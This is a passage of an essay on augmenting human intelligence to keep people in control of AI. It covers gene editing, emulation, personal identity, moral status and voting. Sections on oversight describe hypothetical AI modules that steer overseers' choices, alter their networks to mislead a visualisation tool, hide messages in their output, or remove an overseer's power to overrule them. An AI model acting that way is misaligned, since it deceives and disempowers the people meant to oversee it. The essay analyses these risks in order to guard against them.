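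Nobody forces these parents, which is an important difference from the forced sterilisations that governments carried out in the twentieth century. But free choices can still divide a society if most people can't afford to make them. D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't. A six-point advantage is small next to what private schools and inheritance provide, but a 50-point advantage would not be. Since most of the underlying studies used Europeans, families of other ancestries would get less for their money.

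### Changing an adult brain

Adults can consent to gene editing, and they don't need two decades to grow up. But their brains are harder to edit. An engineer can edit a fertilised egg by changing one cell, and every later cell inherits the change. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no one has a good way to get editing tools into most of them.

Suppose a set of edits would add 4 SD if made in an embryo. If only half of an adult's brain cells received the editing tools, and only half of the intended edits worked in each of those cells, the gain would be around 1 SD, assuming it is proportional to the number of edits made. The gain would probably be smaller, because some of the genes are active only in childhood and the periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. This is why Benson-Tilsen regards even 2 or 3 SD as optimistic.

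Editing tools also damage DNA. If each edit had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, a hundred edits would harm nearly one cell in ten. A laboratory that works on embryos can grow copies of an edited cell, read their DNA and throw away the damaged ones, but this can't be done with a living person's neurons.

A different idea is to treat adults with signalling molecules that activate whole networks of genes, such as those that let children learn easily. If a few molecules can control these networks, as hormones do with others, the treatment might be fairly simple. Benson-Tilsen says he hasn't looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. Making an adult brain more childlike could disrupt what the person has already learned.

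Surgeons might instead add neurons. Benson-Tilsen imagines growing more than 100 million in a laboratory and implanting them, a larger version of experiments aimed at repairing brain damage. That is only 0.6 per cent of the neurons in the cortex. Researchers don't know how to grow high-quality neurons, and their arrangement may matter as much as their number. There is some evidence that human brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, can connect to a mouse's brain. But if thinking depends mostly on connections between distant regions, extra neurons in one place might not improve it much.

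The tissue could also stay outside the skull, where it would have room to grow, and connect to the brain through electrodes, but that would bring back all the problems of implants. In Kitamura's model, organoids add to a person's mental capacity with no upper limit, while AI ability grows exponentially. The model assumes that more tissue means more capacity, which nobody has tested. It also leads to absurd amounts of tissue. If AI ability started level with a person's and doubled every year, they would need one extra brain's worth of tissue to keep up after one year, three after two years and 1,023 after ten.

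### Whole brain emulation

Brain emulation would remove the limits of biological tissue. Scientists would work out how neurons behave, scan a particular brain in enough detail to record its connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. Engineers could then speed up the emulation, copy it, inspect any part of it and test one change at a time. Emulation is the only form of augmentation that would give a human mind the advantages in speed and copying that AI systems have.

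Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 scientists published a map of the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A simple simulation based on the map could predict which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and roughly a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

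A wiring map still leaves out much of what a brain does. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, scientists partly understand the processes in a neuron that take less than a second, but hardly anyone understands those that take more than about five seconds. Over minutes to days, learning changes the strength of the connections between neurons and which genes the neurons use. An emulation with only the fast processes might react to a question but be unable to follow a long argument or remember it. Most emulation researchers aren't studying the slow processes, because they have enough other problems. Biologists have had a wiring map of a worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but the map alone has not been enough to reproduce how the worm behaves and learns.

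It would also be hard to tell whether an emulation was accurate. Running a complete emulation to see if it thinks like the original brain would be extremely expensive, and researchers testing a single part often wouldn't know how it should behave.

A partly completed project could be dangerous for the reason Shulman gave. A team that had reproduced how the cortex learns might have AGI before it could emulate any particular person. The parts of the brain beneath the cortex, which have more to do with what a person wants, vary more in structure and would take much more work to model. A team could therefore build a working intellect well before it could give that intellect human motives.

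## Whether an augmented person's decisions would still be their own

If augmentation worked, a government could appoint a person with an AI module in their brain to a board that approves new AI systems. The appointment would add human control only if the person could disagree with the module and overrule it. Otherwise the board would have gained another AI system, and the public might wrongly believe that a human was in charge of that system.

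To disagree with her module and prevail, an augmented official needs a view that doesn't come from it and the power to stop a plan it recommends. Ordinary officials can lack these too, if they believe whatever an adviser tells them or have no power to overrule him. But an ordinary official can send her adviser out of the room and think. An augmented official might not know which thoughts to set aside if the module felt like part of her own mind.

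### The comparison with the limbic system

The limbic system is a group of structures deep in the brain that are involved in emotion and in drives such as hunger. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, does most of the reasoning and planning. Some supporters of merging hope that people would be to AI as the limbic system is to the cortex, so that people supplied the wants and AI worked out how to satisfy them. *We have to Upgrade* suggests that humans might become something like "the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". (The amygdala is a part of the limbic system that helps produce fear.)

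Urban's article on Neuralink suggests that if the AI disagreed with your strategy at work, it might feel like an internal debate, much like the one you have when you want both to procrastinate and to work. The idea seemed wrong to Urban at first because he kept imagining an outside voice in his head, but one night it "clicked" that the AI would be him. He gives no argument for this beyond the change in his intuition. Even if he is right about how it would feel, a thought can feel like your own when somebody else has put it there.

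niplav objects that the limbic system isn't a more intelligent agent than the cortex with different goals. The cortex isn't a separate agent with its own goals either. Both parts of the brain develop from the same genes and die with the same body, so neither can gain by leaving the other behind. An AI module would have whatever aims its training had given it, and a copy could go on running in a data centre after its user had died.

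The cortex also doesn't always serve the limbic system. Someone on a diet may keep no biscuits in the house because she knows she will want one later. Her plan works because a craving can't make plans. If people were the craving and AI the planner, the AI could arrange things so that their objections never came up. This would be harmless if the AI cared about what they wanted, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that.

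### Giving an AI system access to the brain

Shulman argues that nobody should let an advanced AI system read from and write to human brains unless they trust it. He adds that a system that was trying to help would already understand people very well through speech, so a direct link to the brain would add little even if the system were trustworthy. A possible exception is a modest, thoroughly tested module that a person could use to oversee a more powerful system, but the module might miss whatever the more powerful system was able to hide.

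Writing to the brain is more dangerous than talking to someone because, as niplav points out, humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them with words, but never had to defend themselves against signals sent straight to their nerve cells. Engineers could restrict a device to sending a few bits to one region of the brain. This would make it less useful and might not protect the person enough, because activity in one region can affect others.

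A device that can only read the brain avoids this danger, but it could help an AI system learn human psychology faster. Its user would get the answers on a screen, where the system could still try to manipulate her. niplav imagines an overseer who inspects an AI system's network with a visualisation tool. If the system understood both the tool and the overseer's psychology, it could alter its network so that the picture seemed to show it suffering from a lack of freedom.

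niplav suggests that a close connection might also let a person follow an AI system's reasoning as it happened and notice, for example, that the system was hiding messages in its output. But if the system's aims differed from hers, it would have a reason to remove her power to overrule it. niplav concludes that merging can help with alignment only if the AI system is already aligned, or isn't the kind of system that pursues a goal as far as it can.

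Other people could misuse the connection too. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on medical brain-computer interfaces, warns of "brainjacking", in which an attacker uses an implant's wireless link to steal brain data or change the stimulation. The manufacturer could do the same without breaking in, since it already sends the software updates. The essay proposes that regulators require a log of every update, independent audits and a way to restore the previous version.

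Kunz and colleagues built a safeguard into their decoder for inner speech. It starts only when the participant silently thinks "chitty chitty bang bang", which helps keep the device from reading more than she wants. A similar password could stop a module from writing anything to a user's brain until she asked, but she would still have to judge what it then wrote.

### When the module proposes 99 options out of 100

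Shulman claims that a hybrid would in effect become an AI system. This is clearly true in the sense that the thinking would happen in the AI module, but whether the module would also make the decisions depends on how the work is divided between it and the person.

Suppose a company asks the board for permission to train a new system. A board member thought of one of the 100 possible responses, and her module thought of the other 99. She may still have more than 1 per cent of the control, because she can choose among options she didn't propose, as a diner does when ordering from a menu.

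Ashby's way of measuring selection gives a better idea of her contribution. If she compares all 100 responses and could pick any of them, her choice supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the module picks one and she can only approve or reject it, she supplies at most one bit. If she approves 99 times out of 100, her average contribution falls to about 0.08 bits. However, her one rejection might prevent a disaster, so we also need to know who frames the choice and who can check the options:

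| Who frames the choice | She or an independent expert can check the options | Only the module can check the options |
|---|---|---|
| She sets the conditions first | She controls the result, though the module does most of the work | She sets the goal but can't tell whether an option meets it |
| The module selects what she sees | She can block a bad option but may never hear of a better one | Her approval adds nothing |

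For example, she might insist that the company can shut the system down and that outsiders can test it. The module then finds 99 arrangements that seem to meet both conditions. If she can confirm that the one she picks does meet them, the decision is largely hers.

Now suppose the module instead shows her three licences of different lengths and leaves out the option of refusing. She can study all three and choose freely among them, but the company will get a licence whichever one she picks. The one option she thought of herself matters here, because if it was to refuse, she can still choose it.

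Someone else could check the options for her, perhaps with a second module. If each module misses a dangerous flaw 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If both modules run on the same AI model and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10 per cent, and the second module would give her false confidence.

A module that can write to her brain could also make her feel that she had checked when she hadn't. She might then believe she was in the middle column of the table when she was in the last one.

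Outsiders couldn't tell from an augmented person's approval rate alone whether she was a real check on her AI module. She might approve 99 per cent of its proposals because they are good or because she no longer reads them. Auditors could find out by slipping in some proposals with known flaws. If she rejected most of those, she would be providing some check, at least on the kinds of flaws auditors know how to plant. They could also ask her to review old decisions with the module switched off. But her brain might have adapted to the module and work badly without it, so this test could make her look less capable than she was.

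### How AI suggestions change people's views

Writing assistants already offer people suggestions while they are forming their opinions. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested biased completions for their sentences. Their views moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards, and most of them didn't notice the bias. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026.

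Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people, whether before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift in their views. The suggestions also changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion have in effect written the opinion themselves, and writing something can make you believe it. If so, the effect could be stronger with an AI module, since its suggestions would feel even more like the user's own thoughts.

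In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. People wrote about whether social media is good for society, and a model instructed to take one side offered a suggestion whenever they paused, typically for two seconds. The researchers interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions in all. Writers often started judging the suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed the ones the model had suggested. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

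When the model suggested a topic, the writer was much more likely to include it in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. But the model based its suggestions on what the person had already typed, so some of this link could exist because writers who were already heading towards a topic prompted the suggestion.

These writers had little at stake, and their views could shift without any fact proving them wrong. An overseer would have more reason to be careful and more evidence to check. But she couldn't rely on a warning or on feeling in control.

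As a simple precaution, a person could write down her own view before seeing the AI system's. This is easy with a chatbot, which she can leave closed until she has finished. It would be much harder with a module that picked up a problem from her brain activity before she had put it into words.

### Brain stimulators and the sense of agency

A brain stimulator can affect its user without suggesting anything. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, poorly tuned deep brain stimulation can change a patient's mood and thinking. Newer devices read brain activity and adjust the current automatically, and researchers hope to treat depression in a similar way. The essay raises the question of who controls a person's behaviour when a device keeps detecting and changing her emotional state. It also describes a worry that patients will defer to the algorithm and lose trust in themselves.

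A change of mood doesn't by itself make someone's decisions less her own. A patient who recovers from depression may make very different choices and consider them more her own. But some unpleasant feelings are useful to a person overseeing AI. If a device treated an overseer's anxiety as a symptom, it might calm her just as she was becoming rightly alarmed by a plan. She would still make the decision, but without the feeling that would have made her check the plan again.

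### Whether the original person would survive

A government that appointed someone before her augmentation might also wonder whether she was still the same person afterwards. *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (Walker, 2008) traces this worry to Aristotle, who thought that your friend wouldn't survive becoming a god. If you wished that for her because you wanted the best for her, you would really be wishing for a god to replace her.

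The same might be true of a person who became vastly more intelligent. Walker points out that a person's right to alter herself covers only changes she would survive as the same person. If an operation ended her existence and created someone else, she would have consented to her own death, but the new person wouldn't have consented to anything. Augmenting an adult would then raise the same consent problem as engineering a child.

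Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, argues that supporters of radical enhancement haven't shown that anyone would survive it. The answer depends on what a person is, and she describes four main theories:

- A person is a soul or non-physical mind, and survives if the enhanced body keeps it.
- A person is a particular brain and body, and can't survive the replacement of that material.
- A person is a pattern of memories and other mental features, and could survive in new material if the pattern continued.
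- There is no self, so there is nobody whose survival could be in question.

Supporters of merging usually hold the third theory, which Kurzweil calls patternism. Schneider first raises an objection that Thomas Reid made in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes an officer and later a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If shared memories make someone the same person, then the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy isn't the general, which is a contradiction. A patternist can avoid this by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories, but then someone could change into almost anyone, as long as each step was small.

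Schneider's next objection adapts a case of Derek Parfit's. A machine scans an astronaut's brain, destroys it and builds an exact copy on another planet. If the machine had left the original brain intact, the astronaut would still be on Earth, and the person on the other planet would obviously be someone else. Schneider argues that destroying the original can't turn the copy into the astronaut, so having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person.

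Schneider then applies this to gradual replacement, imagining a doctor who replaces 1 per cent of someone's neurons at each visit with artificial ones that do the same job. After 100 visits the brain consists entirely of new material, like the astronaut's copy. It seems absurd to say that the person died at any particular visit, so she concludes that something must be deeply wrong with patternism.

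That conclusion is too quick. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time eventually becomes bald, although no single strand makes the difference, and this doesn't show that anything is wrong with the idea of baldness. Survival might have a blurred boundary too. Gradual replacement also differs from the astronaut's case because it produces no second candidate for being the original, unless somebody saves the old neurons and rebuilds the brain from them.

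Walker thinks gradual change could preserve a person. He imagines that a disease slowly destroys his body while scientists from Mars replace each part, and finally his neurons, with devices that work equally well. Everyone who knows him thinks he is the same person, so belonging to the human species may not be essential to who he is. Becoming far more intelligent over several decades might be like growing from an embryo into an adult. He isn't sure the change must be slow, since a caterpillar turns into a butterfly quickly. He answers the objection that technology makes the change unnatural by saying that people already shape who they become when they choose their friends and education.

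Walker offers these replies only as suggestions. The Martian parts do the same work as the ones they replace, whereas an AI module would do something new. The comparison with an embryo also proves less than a government would need. An adult may be the same individual as the embryo, but she has kept no promises or values from that time, because she had none. A government that appointed someone for her honesty would need her to stay honest, and she could lose that honesty while remaining the same individual.

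### Adding to the brain or replacing it

In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility", which means not staking your life on a disputed theory of what you are. Experiments can't easily settle which theory is right, because an exact copy would sincerely believe it was the original. They think it would be easier to test whether a chip can support consciousness. Surgeons could replace part of a patient's brain with a chip, and if part of her experience vanished, she could probably report it.

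They advise people to add to healthy brain tissue rather than replace it, and prefer biological enhancement to invasive chips that take over the brain's work. They also want regulators to make companies tell customers about the dispute over identity as well as the medical risks. An AI module that left the brain intact would fit their first recommendation, but they warn that a large enough addition might still end the original person.

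Turner and Schneider also discuss the view that being the same person depends partly on the story you tell about your own life. In their example, software edits pictures from a wearable camera into a story, which might leave the camera's owner with less reason to write her own. An AI module could similarly explain to an overseer why she made her past decisions, and she might accept the explanation even if it didn't match her actual reasons.

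Kitamura's model, by contrast, assumes that enlarging the brain with organoids creates a risk to identity that rises with the amount of tissue, while adding a machine creates none. Kitamura has no measurements for either assumption, and the second simply rules out Turner and Schneider's worry that even a supplementary device could change someone too much.

But extra tissue, unlike a machine, raises the model's limit on valid consent, so Kitamura recommends combining the two. Suppose someone wants four times her natural mental capacity. With tissue alone, she needs three extra brains' worth. If a machine supplies two, she needs only one brain's worth of tissue, and the risk to her identity is smaller.

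But the limit on valid consent would then depend on the equivalent of two brains instead of four. To raise that limit, the augmented person would need more tissue, which would again increase the risk to her identity. Kitamura says the combination has a controlled identity risk and no limit on valid consent, but in the model the augmented person can't keep the risk low and also raise the limit indefinitely.

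### Minds that extend into tools

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can extend into the tools a person uses. On this view, the module could be part of the person's mind rather than an outside influence. In their example, Inga remembers where a museum is, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They think the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Turner and Schneider add that if a device is part of a patient's own thinking, using it arguably makes her more independent.

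"The Extended Mind" argues that a notebook is part of the mind of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on it to remember things. A supporter of AI modules could likewise say that a module would be part of an overseer's mind, so its conclusions would be hers and it would make no sense to ask which of the two had prevailed. But Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, and the notebook has no aims. A module's conclusions would depend on how a company had trained it, and the company could change them with an update.

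Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts it automatically, as Inga trusts her memory. An overseer who trusted her module that way would no longer check it.

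## Whether augmented people would count as human, and who would hold political power

Suppose an augmented official keeps her own judgement and overrules her AI module whenever she sees fit. Everyone else still has to decide whether she is among the "people" who should keep a share in governing AI, and whether her abilities entitle her to a bigger share than theirs. These decisions are separate, because a society could accept augmented people as fully human but refuse to let them rule, or obey them while doubting that they were human.

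### Four tests of who counts

The simplest test of whether augmented people count as human is whether they belong to the human species. Hughes (2004), in *Humanism for personhood*, quotes the bioethicists George Annas and Lori Andrews, who want a treaty making it a "crime against humanity" to improve genomes in ways children could inherit. They fear that such changes would produce a new species, and they think human rights depend on belonging to the human one.

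A patient with an implant passes this test, and so does a hybrid, because electronics don't change DNA. A person with a heavily edited genome would usually pass too. The genomes Benson-Tilsen proposes would combine variants that ordinary people already carry, so people with them could presumably still have children with other humans. The answer is less clear if engineers add genes that no human has ever had. Brey (2008) thinks such genes might change someone so much that she was no longer fully identifiable as *Homo sapiens*. An emulation fails the test because it has no cells.

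A test of descent and continuity would count as human anyone whose life began as a human life and has continued since. The child with the edited genome passes because she has human parents, whatever her genome contains. The hybrid passes if the original person survives augmentation. An emulation preserves someone's memories but not her body, and philosophers disagree about which of these matters.

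A test of capacities does not depend on biology. Hughes follows John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs* gives a longer list of capacities that includes autonomy, language, sociability and moral agency. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* applies the same idea to animals with human brain cells. If such an animal had every capacity that gives an adult human full moral status, killing it would be morally equivalent to killing a human.

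| Case | Species | Descent and continuity | A person's capacities | Law today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with an implant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid whose module does most of the reasoning | Yes | Yes, if the original person survives | Yes, if she has them without the module | Yes |
| Person with a heavily edited genome | Yes, unless the edits go far beyond existing human variants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
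| Emulation that can be copied | No | Disputed | Yes, if it is conscious and really thinks | No established right |

Some unaugmented people, such as newborn babies and people with profound brain injuries, lack several of the capacities on the test's list, yet hardly anyone thinks they have no human rights. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explores how hard it is to reconcile this view with common beliefs about animals of similar ability. In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, the political scientist Joshua Dienstag concludes that no single characteristic belongs to all humans and only to humans.

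A society could accept anyone who passes either the species test or the capacities test. This would protect both babies and emulations, but it would also include any AI system with a person's capacities, which might then vote on the rules meant to restrain it. People who support augmentation to keep a human share in governing AI therefore have a reason to prefer descent as the test for voting, even if capacities are a better guide to whose interests matter.

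### Counting hybrids and copies

A hybrid shouldn't lose her standing just because her module does most of the reasoning. If she can still make plans and answer for what she has done with the module switched off, her own brain has the capacities that matter. The case is harder if the module has them too. Hughes wants citizenship for all persons, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine", and by that standard a hybrid might contain two persons, each with a claim to a vote.

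People who share thoughts through implants raise the opposite problem, because they might come to think as a single mind. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* warns that advances in brain-to-brain interfaces will soon require clear rules on what counts as a collection of individual minds. One crude solution is to give each living human body one vote, so that nobody could gain a vote by buying a module or lose one by joining a network.

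That rule gives an emulation no vote. But giving every emulation a vote would be worse for everyone else. In an election that would otherwise end 51,000 to 49,000, the owner of one emulation could reverse the result by running 2,001 copies on polling day. Giving the original and all its copies a single vote between them would prevent this, but it would be unfair to a copy that had lived separately for 20 years and no longer agreed with the others. Parliament might make each copy wait 18 years to vote, as children do. These would have to be calendar years, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could live through 18 years in less than a week. Even then, someone who could afford to keep thousands of copies running for 18 years could buy an election.

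### Whether some beings could matter more than persons

Even if augmented and ordinary people all count as persons, they might not be equals. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears that augmentation will destroy the basis of equal rights, and that posthumans might even enslave ordinary humans. The philosopher Allen Buchanan answers that equal rights never depended on equal ability. He thinks a person is a being who can reason about what to do and take part in holding others to account, and that exceeding this threshold by more doesn't make someone more of a person. On his view, augmented people would be more capable but have the same moral status as everyone else.

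The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that "post-persons", with a higher moral status than persons, are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. He borrows a distinction from Thomas Douglas between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes moral status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but very large ones might. Similarly, a language school can put students of varying ability in the same intermediate Spanish class and still have an advanced class. If personhood has a weak threshold, everyone alive today can have equal moral status while a being far beyond the human range has a higher one.

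Buchanan also holds that persons are inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher status. Jeff McMahan replies that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that in an extreme emergency it could be right to sacrifice a few nuclear workers to save a town. If saving a million ordinary people would justify sacrificing one innocent ordinary person but not one post-person, the post-person would have a higher status.

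It is still hard to say what would give a being this higher status, and Agar thinks we should expect that. If the criterion is a form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would already be a post-person. He therefore suggests relying on the judgement of sincere beings who reason better than we do, much as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. He expects them to find a higher status because we already recognise three levels: rocks (which have no status), animals that can feel, and persons. Since there is unlimited room for reasoning better than ours, he thinks it would be surprising if the levels stopped at persons.

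Agar calls this argument only moderately strong, but it is weaker than that. The levels of moral status we recognise correspond to differences in kind: animals can suffer, unlike rocks, and people can answer for their actions, unlike sheep. Nobody has identified a further difference of that sort, and three examples don't show that there is one. Deferring to superior minds is also much riskier here than in mathematics, because post-persons would gain a great deal if we accepted their higher status, and by Agar's account we couldn't follow their reasons. Mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1, and anyone can check their proof step by step.

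The argument also doesn't apply equally to every proposal for augmentation. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* supports raising abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects levels that greatly exceed this. People at 7 SD would be slightly beyond the present range, so Agar might accept their enhancement, but he probably wouldn't accept the linked minds at 9 to 12 SD.

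### What a higher status would mean for everyone else

Agar objects to creating post-persons even if they never do anything wrong. People now perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and most people think this is permissible because humans have a higher status than monkeys. Post-persons would have a higher status than ordinary people, so they might be equally entitled to experiment on them. Ordinary people would make useful subjects because post-persons would be descended from them. They could expect little in return, just as nobody offers a monkey a new treatment for Parkinson's disease before every human patient has had it. Agar thinks we should avoid this risk, since nobody has a duty to create post-persons.

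The philosopher Ron Sandler replied, in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, that unaugmented people would keep their current moral status because it depends on their own capacities and relationships. A commenter pointed out that they could still lose out. If most chickens became as clever as chimpanzees, the rest would be as valuable as before but would be fed last when food was short. Sandler accepted this and compared it to population growth, which also reduces each person's share without wronging anyone. But he thought it wrong to deliberately create a situation in which some beings have to be sacrificed for others. That exception covers the case that worries Agar, if the people creating post-persons can foresee it.

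Douglas takes a position between them. He thinks a higher status is possible and might leave unaugmented people less immune to harm, but that this need not make them worse off overall. He suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in extreme emergencies. Someone might reasonably accept a slightly greater risk of being sacrificed in such an emergency in return for a much lower risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Agar expects the difference to be large, because the gaps between rocks, animals and persons are large.

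Augmentation might instead lower a person's moral status. *Weak transhumanism* mentions J. Gray's argument that radical enhancement could act as a "moral status de-enhancer". An example might be a hybrid whose own ability to reason withered from disuse.

If good enough reasoning confers a higher moral status, a superintelligent AI system might have that status even if no one were augmented, provided it could have moral status at all. Agar's reason for not creating post-persons would then also be a reason for not building superintelligence.

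### What the law says about augmented people

Human rights law does not define "human". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives rights to all human beings, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen a vote under equal suffrage. People normally become citizens by birth or naturalisation, so an implant or an edited genome does not affect their citizenship. An emulation has no ordinary route to citizenship because it is not born. Augmented people can also hold office. The US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35 who has lived in the country for 14 years, but it does not bar people with brain implants.

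Augmented people might have a legal right to vote and still be kept from voting. Blodgett-Ford (2021), in *Human Enhancements and Voting*, distinguishes moderate changes, after which others still see a person as human, from extreme ones that put that person's humanity in doubt. She expects legal challenges to the votes of people with extreme changes, such as someone whose consciousness is spread over a network. But she also expects discrimination against people with moderate changes, because Americans in power have often kept those they considered "other" or "lesser" from voting. After the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting, southern states kept most Black people from the polls for about a century with devices such as poll taxes and literacy tests.

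The same history gives unaugmented people reason to worry. Blodgett-Ford thinks that if augmentation became normal, others might see them as disabled and deny them the vote. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 bans states from making voters prove that they can read or have reached a certain level of education. It would presumably also rule out a test that only augmented people could pass. But the Act doesn't cover naturalisation, where applicants must already take a civics test, so a government could make immigrants pass such a test before becoming citizens.

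Laws on "neurorights" mostly protect what is in the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information obtained from it, and in 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws. UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked whether existing human rights are sufficient or people need new ones, such as mental privacy and psychological continuity. A right to psychological continuity might protect a hybrid from a software update that changed her personality, but it wouldn't determine how much political power she could hold.

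The widest agreement so far is a recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It came into force on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025), but isn't legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). UNESCO's summary says that rules on augmentation should not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. Healthy children should not have neurotechnology merely to improve their performance, and workers must be free to refuse it and stop using it at any time.

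The summary contains no rule specifically for augmented voters or officials. An overseer with an AI module would still have some protection as a worker, because her employer couldn't make her keep using it. People affected by her decisions would have to rely on ordinary rules about public office, which nobody wrote with modules in mind. For example, a rule that makes officials declare their shares and gifts might not require them to declare who made the device in their brain.

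### Wikler's argument for restricting the unaugmented

The philosopher Daniel Wikler argues that a society of augmented people might be justified in taking away some rights from everyone else. Hanson (2009) quotes the main steps of his argument in *Future Incompetence*. A person with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but become incompetent in a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. Others then supervise her and limit her rights for her own protection. If most people became much more intelligent, they would arrange society to suit themselves, and people of today's average ability would become incompetent in the same way. Wikler concludes that the augmented would then be within their rights to restrict the rest, presumably with humane intentions.

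Suppose nearly everyone gained 45 IQ points. Someone who stayed at 100 would be as far below the average as a person with an IQ of 55 is now. Her abilities would not have changed, but she might be unable to understand an ordinary employment contract or judge whether a product was safe. Hanson calls this a great test for anyone who thinks superior minds should be allowed to run other people's lives, since they would have to let their augmented descendants run theirs.

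In *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* (2023), Gentzel replies from classical liberalism. Gentzel accepts that competent people may sometimes restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but denies that this allows augmented people to restrict people of normal ability. This distinction makes sense if competence is a threshold, as personhood is for Buchanan. A normal adult can understand her choices well enough to run her own life, even if other people are more intelligent.

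Wikler could answer that the neighbour does change it, by making her choices harder. The disagreement is then about who has to adapt when society becomes too complicated for some of its members. Present-day practice gives Wikler less support than he suggests. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, cite an estimate that completing a US tax return takes an IQ of around 90, and more than 20 per cent of adults score lower. Those adults find someone to help them and go on voting, and the government doesn't put them under supervision. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further by requiring states to recognise disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Augmented people could similarly write simpler contracts, or pay for advisers, before considering taking away anyone's rights.

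A few hundred augmented overseers couldn't rearrange society the way Wikler's majority could, but AI systems might. If AI systems ran the economy in ways that only a handful of augmented people could understand, everyone else would be in the position of the farm worker who has moved to the city, and those few would be their natural guardians.

### Why better judgement does not confer a right to rule

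A surgeon knows much better than her patient whether an operation is likely to succeed, but she still needs the patient's consent. Augmented overseers would be in a similar position. They might be the only people able to estimate that a new AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance of ending most cancers. But whether to build it also depends on how much risk people are willing to take, and the people taking the risk have a claim to decide that.

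The estimate can be hard to separate from the decision. An overseer has to choose which risks to investigate and which outcomes count as catastrophes, and those choices can determine the result before anyone votes. She would therefore need to publish them in terms that unaugmented people could dispute. Someone who can't check the 1 per cent estimate can still object that the overseer counted only deaths and ignored the loss of self-government.

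Augmented people might also be better at deciding which risks are worth taking. One commenter on Sandler's essay suggested that unaugmented people might have a duty to defer on moral questions to people with a much greater capacity for compassion. Deferring might be wise, just as following a trusted friend's advice can be, but unaugmented people would need to keep their vote so that they could stop deferring if they changed their minds.

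Another commenter, Wendell Wallach, imagined a teenager whose emotional and mental development has been sped up and who sues for the right to vote. If ability did confer that right, she would have a strong case, but by the same reasoning many adults might lose the vote. Democracies use age as a rough minimum and then count everyone's vote equally, partly because few people trust the government to judge voters' ability.

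Dienstag gives a deeper reason for equal votes. He argues that equality is a political achievement, which people maintain by making decisions together, much as friends maintain a friendship. Equality never depended on people being biologically the same, so augmentation needn't destroy it. He expects genetically modified people to be human enough to join the political conversation, but worries that they will withdraw from it and treat themselves as superior.

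### Unequal access

Blackford recounts that in 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted humanity would split, with one part developing "a fully balanced humanity" and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". The split would be more likely if only rich families or rich countries could afford augmentation. Jefferson and colleagues raise the possibility of an elite that is very good at politics and uses its skill to serve itself. Such an elite could draft the laws and choose the options without taking away anyone's vote.

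Musk's answer is to give a module to everyone who wants one. This would help, but people who could afford only the cheapest module might get one that carried advertising or ran slowly, as with software today. Universal access would also put pressure on people who didn't want a device in their brain. A formal right to refuse would do little to protect them if they needed a module to follow public debate.

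Blackford also points out that radical enhancement would change the values by which people later judge whether it was a good idea. If an augmented population looked back and approved, this might show that augmentation was right, or only that it had changed what people approved of. A society that wants consent has to get it from unaugmented people beforehand.

### Brain-computer interfaces as instruments of repression

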